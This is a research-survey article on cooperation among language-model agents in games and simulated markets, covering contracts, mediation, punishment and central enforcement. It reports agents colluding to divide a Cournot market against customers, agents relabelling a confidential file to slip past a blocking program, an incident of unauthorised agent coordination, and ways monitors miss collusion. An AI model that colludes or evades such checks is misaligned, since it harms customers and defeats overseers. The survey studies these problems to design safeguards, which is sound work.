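Contracts can also leave one party worse off than if everyone had defected. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have received from universal defection. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets from full cooperation. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions, and Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude can be "overly nice" under contracts. The scores in the table average everyone's payoffs, so they don't show these one-sided deals.

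### What happens when better-paid models spread

The averages give every model an equal share of the population, but users would probably switch to agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this switching with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which each model's share grows with its payoff. In each of 1,000 steps, they multiply a model's share by e^(0.1u), where u is its average payoff against the current population, and then rescale the shares to add up to 1.

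In the prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism, an agent that always defects earns 1 more than one that always cooperates, whatever the rest of the population does. The defector's share of the population therefore grows by about 10.5 per cent per step relative to the cooperator's, or about 22,000-fold over 100 steps. This is why GPT-4o died out when there was no mechanism, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

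Selection had the opposite effect under repetition, mediation and contracts. Models that failed to return cooperation, delegate or sign earned less and became rarer, so the remaining models met better partners and scores rose to 0.99 or higher. There is no result for reputation because the method needs a payoff for each fixed line-up of models, and partners keep changing under reputation.

In this calculation, the six models play as they did before, and only their shares change. A score near 1 means that the surviving models cooperate almost perfectly with one another, but it does not show that they could withstand a newcomer built to exploit them.

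### Does this favour mechanisms over kind agents?

Tewolde and colleagues argue that prosocial prompts and training help only if users or providers choose to apply them, and that competition rewards those who don't. A mechanism works on selfish agents, and in these experiments selection made it more effective.

The argument is convincing for one-off meetings in which kind agents cannot recognise each other, but CoopEval contains no agent designed to be kind. It prompts every model to maximise its own points, so models may defect in one-off games partly because they are following instructions. GPT-4o is also a poor substitute for a kind agent, because in some cases it identified the dominant action but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

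Other experiments show that models differ widely in how they behave when cooperation no longer serves their interests. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly in ten-round games with an announced end. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Four Anthropic models cooperated at least 69 per cent of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which defects in CoopEval's one-off games.

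Players cannot be punished for defecting in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, so its cooperation depended on the prospect of future rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. This might reflect a disposition to cooperate, though Affonso notes that the model may not reason backwards from the last round. The data on these stronger models are also limited, because each played only one trial of every game against each fixed strategy.

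Platform designers have reason not to rely on agents' dispositions, because an upgraded agent may behave quite differently. Among OpenAI's small models in the same study, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano.

These mechanisms also rest on assumptions. CoopEval's games have two to four basic actions, everyone knows all the payoffs, and software enforces every contract perfectly. If collection were unreliable, a larger payment would be needed to deter defection, as with the fine in the opening section. Real contracts don't cover every action.

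*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tests agents on a task closer to real contracting. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the right colour for each move, and on many boards at least one of them needed the other's chips. Before play, they negotiate their own contract. In one version, a judge model turns the agreement into a structured contract that software enforces. In another, the judge rereads the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covers a move. Agents cooperated more with contracts than with ordinary trading, but they performed poorly on boards where only one of them needed help. The judge was highly accurate, so the experiment tests whether agents can write workable terms more than whether they can evade them.

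Mediation has also worked in a larger setting. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent makes one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gains 3 from each unit of the other two that it consumes. An agent can take a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. During 200 rounds, they added as many as 16 hostile traders and compared eight conditions, including contracts, reputation, costly sanctions and a court.

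Mediation did best. The mediator can deliver both sides of a trade at once, which leaves no opportunity to cheat. Ng and Shen then refined an attack on it over six rounds, and the best version cut honest agents' payoffs by 13.3 per cent but did not collapse the market. They conclude in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) that preventing defection works better than punishing it. In the terms of the opening section, regimentation did better than sanctions. However, the simulation acts as the mediator, so the agents don't have to consider whether it will carry out its plan.

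### Signals that a partner is similar

Many AI agents run on the same few models, so an agent may often meet a near-copy of itself. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) examined whether knowing this leads agents to cooperate. It tested nine models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, but not the most expensive ones, because the researchers chose partly by cost. In the ordinary one-off prisoner's dilemma, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as in CoopEval.

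They then told each agent that its partner's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. Suppose an agent treats this figure as the probability s that its partner will make the same choice, and expects the partner to defect otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so the agent should cooperate when s is above 50 per cent. If each act of cooperation gave the partner 5 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent.

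This reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's choice as evidence of what similar agents will do, so it supports cooperation here. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes, so it recommends defection even against an exact copy.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity but not at all above that. The models' reasoning was mostly self-interested and seldom mentioned social welfare. The similarity signal therefore changed what a selfish agent expected from cooperating, as the other mechanisms do, but only for agents willing to treat their own choice as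 evidence of what a similar agent would choose.

The models were bad at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. When Kundu and colleagues told them the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that it was irrelevant. Even those two cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100 per cent. Models also overestimated their similarity to others. On a test of expert knowledge, their answers agreed so rarely that scores based on actual agreement led to almost universal defection. When the models instead used each other's answers and explanations to rate how similar they were, they achieved 62 per cent of the possible gain.

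Scores based on agreement about moral questions or personality tests did better, at 71 to 73 per cent. Kundu and colleagues rank similarity second among the mechanisms, just above mediation. But they compare results from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's averages over four games. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, repetition scored 77 per cent and mediation 83, so similarity would rank below both. Similarity also worked much worse with three players. If an agent is 50 per cent similar to each of two others, there is only a 25 per cent chance that both will follow it in cooperating.

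Agents that accept a score without checking it are also easy to manipulate, and Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could do this to deployed agents by supplying false scores. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, study agents that infer similarity from past interactions rather than from a score someone else supplies.

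## Agents that pay to punish and reward each other

In CoopEval, software collected every contract payment and carried out every mediator's plan. Many groups have nobody to do this, so members who object to free-riding have to use their own resources to act against it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models will do so. The models that cooperated best hardly punished anyone, and the model that free-rode most usually stayed where it could not be punished.

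The experiment adapts a study of people, *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006). In that study, 84 participants, in populations of 12, repeatedly chose between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group without sanctions. People were wary of the sanctioning group at first, but by the end almost everyone had joined it and contributions there were high.

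In the version for AI agents, seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chooses a group and decides how many of its 20 tokens to pay into that group's pot. Each pot is multiplied by 1.6, and the group's members share it equally. Members of the sanctioning group can then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gives another member 1 token or takes away 3. The reported payoffs are consistent only if agents in the other group also get the second 20 tokens, so joining the sanctioning group brings no bonus. Agents see what everyone did in the last five rounds, but they cannot talk, and the software renumbers them each round so that none can build a reputation.

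### What it takes to deter a free-rider

If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, an agent that contributes 20 tokens adds 32 to the pot and gets back a seventh of that, about 4.6. It would therefore gain about 15.4 by keeping its 20 tokens. Five punishment tokens would cost it 15, so free-riding would still be slightly profitable. One from each of its six peers would cost it 18, which is enough to make free-riding unprofitable.

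Getting the same result with rewards is more demanding, because every round peers would have to give a contributor 16 tokens more than they give a free-rider. A credible threat of punishment costs nothing while everyone contributes. But when agents punish, each token they spend destroys 4 tokens of social welfare (the one spent and the three removed), whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another.

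Somebody has to be willing to punish. Agents decide on sanctions after the contributions are in the pot, so punishing can only lower the punisher's payoff in that round. If it persuades the free-rider to contribute 20 tokens next time, every member gains 4.6, including those who spent nothing on punishment. Each agent would therefore prefer that the others pay for the punishment. This is called the second-order free-rider problem, and it also explains why the monitor in Axelrod's game never punished anyone. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an agent that always cooperates is a second-order free-rider too, because it never bears the cost of punishing.

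A prosocial agent would contribute without any sanctions if its λ were above about 1.3, since contributing 20 tokens costs it 15.4 and raises social welfare by 12. It would have less reason to punish, because six punishment tokens destroy 24 tokens of welfare and so benefit the group only if the free-rider then contributes fully for more than two rounds.

### Which models joined, contributed and punished

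The prompts gave the agents the rules but no goal. Here, a free-rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer. The figures are averages over five runs, except those for o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning effort, which were run once each because of their cost.

| | Tokens contributed | Payoff per round | In the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
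| People (2006) | 18.3 | – | 93% by the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 43.7 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
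| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over time. Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and the two GPT-4o models became more cooperative or stayed highly cooperative. Among o1-mini agents, contributions fell towards zero as agents left the sanctioning group. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing a fixed amount, often 10 tokens, whatever happened. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperating and defecting, though this pattern is based on only two runs.

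People punished more than they rewarded, while three of the four cooperative models almost always rewarded. This worked well for GPT-4o, which never punished and had the highest payoff, even though it contributed 5 tokens less than Llama. With o3-mini at high reasoning effort, contributions alone would have earned each agent 47.5 tokens a round, but agents averaged 37, less than the 40 they would have earned if they had all free-ridden. Punishment must account for the difference, because nothing else in this game can destroy tokens.

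The threat of punishment probably did not keep Llama cooperating. In one variation, a punishment token removed only 1 token instead of 3, so deterring a free-rider would have taken 16 such tokens. Llama still contributed 18.8. GPT-4o-mini also contributed well, despite spending two in five rounds outside the sanctioning group. None of the variations removed the sanctioning group, so the experiment cannot show how much these models would have contributed without it.

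The agents that most needed deterring mostly avoided the group with sanctions. o1-mini chose the group without them 72 per cent of the time, where it could not be punished. Joining the sanctioning group did not ensure high contributions either. o3-mini at medium effort was in that group every round and used its sanctioning powers, but contributed only 11 tokens. In the human experiment, a voluntary system worked because people moved to it and enforced its norms, but a designer can't count on AI agents to do either when given the same choice.

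### What the models gave as their reasons

Piedrahita and colleagues required each agent to explain its decisions and used GPT-4o to sort the explanations into 15 categories. The cooperative models cited encouraging cooperation in 92 per cent of their contribution decisions, compared with 28 per cent for o1-mini. When o1-mini chose a group, it often cited avoiding risk (37 per cent) or complexity (27 per cent), which the cooperative models rarely did.

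This is weaker evidence of prosocial motives than it seems, because the cooperative models also cited their own payoff in 84 per cent of contribution decisions. In one example, Llama's explanation for paying in 20 tokens was that this would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". The claim about its own payoff is wrong unless others respond with rewards or larger contributions, because an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it pays in. Some of Llama's cooperation may therefore come from misunderstanding the game.

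The wording of the prompt also matters. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the prompt calls the game "a public goods game", which a model probably recognises from its training data. When Piedrahita and colleagues described a community project instead, free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69 to 46 per cent. They treat this change as modest, but it is a reduction of a third. The result comes from a single run, and the new prompt called the sanctioning group "Accountable", which is not a neutral name.

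### Does reasoning make models selfish?

All five poor cooperators in the table are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation. But Llama and o1-mini differ in much more than reasoning. The researchers ran only o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, and it contributed more on average as effort rose, although it also punished more and earned less.

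*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides cleaner evidence. GPT-4o played a one-off public goods game with four players, in which it could contribute all its points or none. It contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 per cent when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its answer also cut cooperation by more than half. The model was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the added reasoning. However, that reasoning was not always neutral, as GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps and one list ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest.

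Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning versions from the same developers:

| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning version | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but only slightly in Claude's, so the size of the effect must depend on how a model was trained. The results for punishment were less consistent. When one player took points from another, GPT-4o paid to punish the taker in 98 per cent of trials and o1 in 59 per cent. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more often than the ordinary versions in that situation, but less often when they were the victims.

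Free-riding also spread within groups. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds without sanctions. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less. All-GPT-4o groups earned about five times as much as all-o1 groups.

The contrast between reasoning and ordinary models has since become less clear. The recent models in CoopEval defected in one-off games with or without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text from reasoning models. But the agents in CoopEval had instructions to maximise their own points, unlike the agents in either of the 2025 experiments. Affonso, whose prompts gave only the rules, the history and a question, also found little effect of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 26.5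 per cent with it. The company that developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's reasoning ability.

These experiments are hard to compare because the same model can behave very differently from one to the next. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 per cent of Li and Shirado's one-off prisoner's dilemmas but only 8 per cent of the time in Affonso's tests. Li and Shirado's prompt described cooperating as giving points to a partner, while Affonso's offered a choice between two letters over repeated rounds.

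Reasoning plausibly makes models follow the payoffs more closely, whether or not those payoffs favour cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a "harmony game", where cooperating is also the best choice for a selfish player. Reasoning versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time, while models without reasoning did not. In terms of u + λW, reasoning makes an agent better at maximising the sum, but λ has to come from its training or instructions.

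*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports a result that doesn't fit this account. The agents shared an objective and could help each other without losing anything, yet OpenAI's o3 still withheld help, and in its private reasoning it repeatedly discussed leverage and bargaining positions. The payoffs gave it no reason to do this. The behaviour looks more like a bargaining habit that the model carried over from elsewhere.

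### Paid punishment in later experiments

Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiment in early 2025 on models from the 2024 generation. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, in which the models choose between groups, on the leading models of 2026. The closest experiments use small open models and give them no choice of group.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a ten-round public goods game with four agents, who could again spend 1 point to deduct 3 from another agent. In human experiments, this option raises contributions. Here it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models with usable data, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment. The models that spent most on punishment also had the largest falls, and two that never punished showed no change. Punishment may have driven contributions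 down, but falling contributions could also have provoked more punishment. These models are also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. In a prisoner's dilemma, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions.

Punishment may also have less to correct in small models. Contributions usually decline over the rounds in human groups, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that contributions by Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose at all six sizes tested. However, in a donation game that Vallinder and Hughes ran over ten generations of agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a somewhat older model, punished sparingly and did somewhat better with the option to punish than without it. Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources.

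Results with a central enforcer look better, but they can be hard to interpret. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), the share of Grok 3 agents contributing anything rose from 16 to 100 per cent once a manager could punish them. But those agents could also talk to each other, and talking alone had raised the share to 95 per cent.

Agents that write their own rules seem to prefer a separate enforcer to punishing each other. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their group in 30 runs across three environments. They proposed many penalties, but always for an overseer or the simulation itself to apply, and never proposed that an agent should pay to punish another.

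## Central enforcement against collusion in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built a separate enforcer of this kind and tested it in a simulated market where cooperation between agents can harm customers. Two firms run by language models can profit by dividing the products between them, and the enforcer is meant to make them compete instead.

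### How dividing the market pays

The market comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024). Each round, two firms decide how many units of products A and B to make. This is a Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities and total supply determines the price. Each product sells for 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total number of units of it that the two firms make. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while firm 2 can make A for 50 and B for 40.

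The benchmark for competition is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, in which each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, its best output is 60 units. The table compares the two outcomes. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay.

| Per round | Competing | Dividing the market |
|---|---|---|
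| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit of both firms | 2,889 | 3,600 |
| Consumer surplus | 2,689 | 1,800 |
| Total | 5,578 | 5,400 |

The two firms gain 711 by dividing the market, but customers lose 889, so social welfare rises only if the measure leaves customers out. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* includes harm to others in its definition of collusion, "secretive cooperation that harms another party".

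The firms face an ordinary social dilemma between themselves. While firm 2 makes 60 units of B, firm 1 could earn an extra 200 that round by making 20 units of B as well. But if firm 2 responded by competing in both products from then on, firm 1 would earn 356 less in every later round. Staying out of the rival's product is therefore more profitable if the chance of another round is at least 36 per cent.

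Lin and colleagues ran their market for 50 rounds. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit but not how many rounds there would be. The agents could not communicate, but they saw recent market data and their own notes. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm took over one product and never went back to the other, and consumer surplus fell to 73 per cent of its competitive level. Many of the six models tested divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

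### The governance graph

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues add an institution around the market without changing the agents' goals. Before the first round, the software issues the institution's rules in a public file called the manifest. The manifest contains a governance graph, which lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted transitions between them. A firm starts as Active and can move to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined firm can regain good standing by changing its behaviour.

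Two programs apply these rules. The Oracle turns market data into evidence, using fixed thresholds and no language model. It looks for four signs of collusion:

- both firms changing output in the same direction at once
- the firms' outputs staying unusually close together
- one firm dominating a product
- a firm concentrating on one product

When the data cross a threshold, the Oracle opens a case under a specific rule. The Controller then applies the consequence only if the manifest lists that transition for a firm in that state. It records every case, transition, penalty and refused request in a permanent log. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can check which rules were in force.

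Suppose firm 1 makes only product A and earns 1,800 a round. The Oracle detects this and the Controller issues a warning, which carries no fine. If firm 1 continues, the lowest fine takes 35 per cent of its profit for the round, or 630. That leaves 1,170, which is less than the 1,444 it would earn by competing. Higher fines take 75 and then 100 per cent, and a suspension stops its production for several rounds. To recover, firm 1 has to spread its output over both products. Two consecutive clean rounds earn it a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level and return to Active through a short probation.

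Each firm gains 356 a round by dividing the market, so a fine of 630 deters a profit-maximising firm if the chance of being fined is at least 56 per cent.

Each round, both firms read a notice with their status, any penalties and advice on how to recover. Three published notices, each from a different run, show firms at different stages of this process. One firm was under review in round 5 and needed one more clean round for relief. Another had paid 3,028 in penalties, including 1,442 in a single round. The third had just regained good standing, and any further concern would put it back under review.

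### No governance, a written prohibition and enforcement

The experiment paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs under each of three conditions, making 90 runs per condition. The first condition had no governance. In the second, the prompt prohibited coordinating, dividing markets and restricting output, and warned that decisions "may be monitored". The third used the governance graph.

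The main outcome is a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on two measures. Specialisation is the difference between a firm's outputs of the two products, divided by their sum. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared shares of a product, which runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. The tier depends on how far each measure exceeds its value in the Nash equilibrium, where a firm already puts 64 per cent of its output into its cheaper product. The second column below expresses the specialisation thresholds as this share of output. High concentration can also raise a run's tier.

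| Tier | Share of a firm's output in one product | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | Up to 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 (mild) | 64–67% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2 (moderate) | 67–74% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3 (strong) | 74–84% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4 (severe) | Over 84% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier | | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The prohibition helped Grok-4 Fast but made GPT-5 Mini worse, so its average effect was small despite large differences between models.

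| Pairing | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Publishing the penalties was not enough to deter the firms. Over the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took action in all but nine runs. The first sanction took effect around round 5, so the experiment mostly shows how enforcement affects collusion as it forms. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier interventions generally also act on collusion as it forms, and that breaking up established collusion is a separate problem.

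The enforcement and prohibition conditions also differ in more than the penalties. Firms under enforcement received a new notice every round with an instruction to "diversify across commodities", which is what lowers the tier. The prohibition was a fixed text with no feedback. A fourth condition, with the notices but no fines, would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

### Did customers benefit?

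Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no prices or consumer surplus, and the tier is a poor substitute for them. The paper mentions that Lin's agents often settled on a split of about 80 units to 5. If the firms split both products this way, with each firm leading in a different one, the run counts as severe collusion. But the price is 57.5, lower than under competition, and each firm earns slightly less than it would by competing.

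The tier score can also miss collusion. Suppose both firms cut their competitive output of each product by 18 per cent, to about 38 and 22 units. Every share stays at its competitive level, so the run scores tier 0. Yet the price is 70, the same as if they had divided the market, and each firm earns 1,582 instead of 1,444. The Oracle might detect the firms cutting output together, but afterwards its other signals would look the same as in a competitive market.

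The profits raise further doubt. Ungoverned firms earned a combined average of 79,829 per run, about what they would earn from 28 rounds of competition. If the runs were longer than that, as Lin's were, the firms earned less on average than they would have by competing. Total profit fell to 66,815 under enforcement, but this may partly reflect the fines. The experiment therefore shows that enforcement stopped firms from specialising, but not that it protected customers.

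*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) provides better evidence on prices. Two firms running DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices directly, and an index scores the result from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. Under a prompt that stressed protecting profits, a penalty lowered prices more than a written warning did. The index averaged 0.57 with no regulator, 0.24 with the warning and 0.08 with the penalty, though there were only seven runs per condition. The penalty grew with how far and how long prices stayed above the competitive level. Penalised agents saw only their reduced profits, and their notes gave no clear sign that they knew a regulator was responsible.

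Garra also added a third seller that chose prices at random around the old competitive level. This pushed the index to −0.37, below the competitive benchmark for that market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) likewise found that prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three forward-looking sellers but only 3 per cent above it with five. Where new sellers can enter, more competition may prevent much of the collusion that an enforcer would otherwise have to stop.

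### When a written rule is enough

A written rule can work much better than it did in the Cournot market. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested agents that had to complete a task using a confidential file they were forbidden to send to another organisation without permission. With no rules, they broke this restriction in 46 of 384 episodes. A brief written rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one reduced it to zero.

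A program meant to block forbidden transfers did worse than the detailed rule. It let 22 through because it checked the file's current label, and some agents relabelled the file before sending it. Another program checked the file's original permissions and let none through. Under that program, agents attempted a forbidden transfer in 51 episodes and went on to complete the task properly in 44 of them.

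The written rule in X probably worked because agents gave up little by obeying it, since they could ask for approval and still earn 9 points instead of 10. The Cournot firms were told to maximise profit but forbidden from using a very profitable way to do it, with no penalty for disobeying. X also gave agents different information under the written rule than under the blocking programs, so it can't show whether prompts or enforcement work better in general either.

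### The case for putting institutions first

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Models, they argue, can acquire goals their developers did not intend, set aside safety training that gets in the way, and collude even when each seems safe on its own. They conclude that safety should rest on rules outside the agents. In their view, a large enough sanction, like the fine in the opening section, secures the desired outcome whatever the agents privately value. They borrow from Crawford and Ostrom's grammar of institutions, in which a norm states what someone must do and a rule adds an "or else". A prohibition in a prompt is a norm, and the governance graph turns it into a rule.

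Pierucci and colleagues also argue that institutions are easier to check than interactions between agents. Testing every pair of agents together takes 45 tests for 10 agents and 4,950 for 100, but a designer has to verify a governance graph only once. This is too optimistic, because a sanction deters only if the Oracle detects the behaviour, and a new agent may find a form of collusion that the Oracle misses. They accept that their approach moves the alignment problem into the design of institutions.

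The effect of a penalty can depend on what an agent wants, so the claim that institutions bind agents regardless of their goals also needs qualifying. A fine deters an agent that wants profit, but it may do nothing to one pursuing something else. A suspension restricts both because it removes the option to act.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take a similar position in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They want researchers to test models together with the institutions they work under. They stress that sanctions need to be understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and they do not call for more punishment. The governance graph does reasonably well on most of these criteria, with its public rules, rising fines and ways back from sanctions. But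 legitimacy depends on who chose the rules, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think people should have a say in choosing them for as long as people bear the consequences.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) offers seven principles for designing such institutions and illustrates them with scientific publishing. It opens with an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents coordinated without authorisation. The last column of the table applies the principles to the Cournot experiment.

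| Principle | In a journal for AI researchers | In the Cournot experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Reviewing earns the right to submit papers | Firms share no common resource |
| Accountable authority | Editors give reasons, and authors can appeal | Public rules and a log, but no appeal |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge soundness apart from importance | The Oracle detects and the Controller enforces |
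| Independent judgement | Reviewers use different models and operators | One detector |
| Criticism and correction | Later reviews can change a paper's standing | Firms can recover but not challenge a finding |
| Human direction | People set goals and agents choose methods | Researchers set rules and firms choose output |
| Adaptation | People compare rules and revise them | Researchers tuned the rules, then fixed them |

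### Objections and replies

An enforcer can detect only what it measures, as the firms that cut output by 18 per cent show. It can measure harm more directly, as Garra's regulator does with prices, but that regulator calculates the competitive price from the market's exact demand formula, which a real authority would have to estimate. Reading the agents' reasoning is not a reliable alternative. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful still kept prices above the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that the law has the same difficulty with human executives and deals with it by judging their conduct.

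The Controller also needs oversight. An auditor can use the public manifest and log to check whether it followed its rules, but not whether the rules were good. In the Cournot market, a firm that specialises because it has lower costs could lose all its profit to fines without having colluded. Törnberg proposes appeals but warns that they can repeat the original bias unless they are truly independent.

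Identifying agents is a more practical difficulty. The experiment has two permanent firms, but on an open platform the owner of a suspended agent could start a copy under a new name with a clean record. Törnberg would hold the people or organisations that operate agents responsible, and keep records of which model each agent uses. Srinivasan (2026) similarly argues that, for legal liability, even perfect logs are not enough without identity standards that link agents to the parties responsible for them. Enforcement would then depend on institutions outside the market, such as registration and courts.

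Finally, institutions that work for people may not work for AI agents. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that any group with a goal has to solve the same basic problems. It reports that the failures in 1,642 records of AI agents at work fit almost perfectly into categories from research on human organisations. But AI agents may need different solutions to those problems. For example, o1-mini tended to avoid the voluntary sanctioning group that almost everyone joined in the human experiment.

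Törnberg accepts that human institutions are only a starting point and proposes testing them by giving matched populations of agents the same tasks under different rules. He has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers, to try this, but reports no results yet. A separate objection is that rules leave a gap even when they work as intended, and Huang and colleagues support this with a proof.

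## Agents that infer what their teammates know: the card game Hanabi

The remedies so far change the rules around the agents, while the TomAbd agent model changes how each agent reasons. A TomAbd agent watches a teammate act, works out what the teammate must have known, and adds that knowledge to its own. Montes, Luck and colleagues (2024) report in *Combining Theory of Mind and Abductive Reasoning in Agent-Oriented Programming* that teams with this ability score much higher in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Montes presents the work as a way to build "empathetic autonomous agents", the individual counterpart to the rule language used for the fishery. But Hanabi players share a goal from the start, so the scores do not show whether understanding others makes an agent cooperate with them.

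### How Hanabi works

In Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, running from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint names one colour or rank and must truthfully point out all of a teammate's cards that match it. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores 0. Otherwise the score is the sum of the top cards on the stacks, up to 25.

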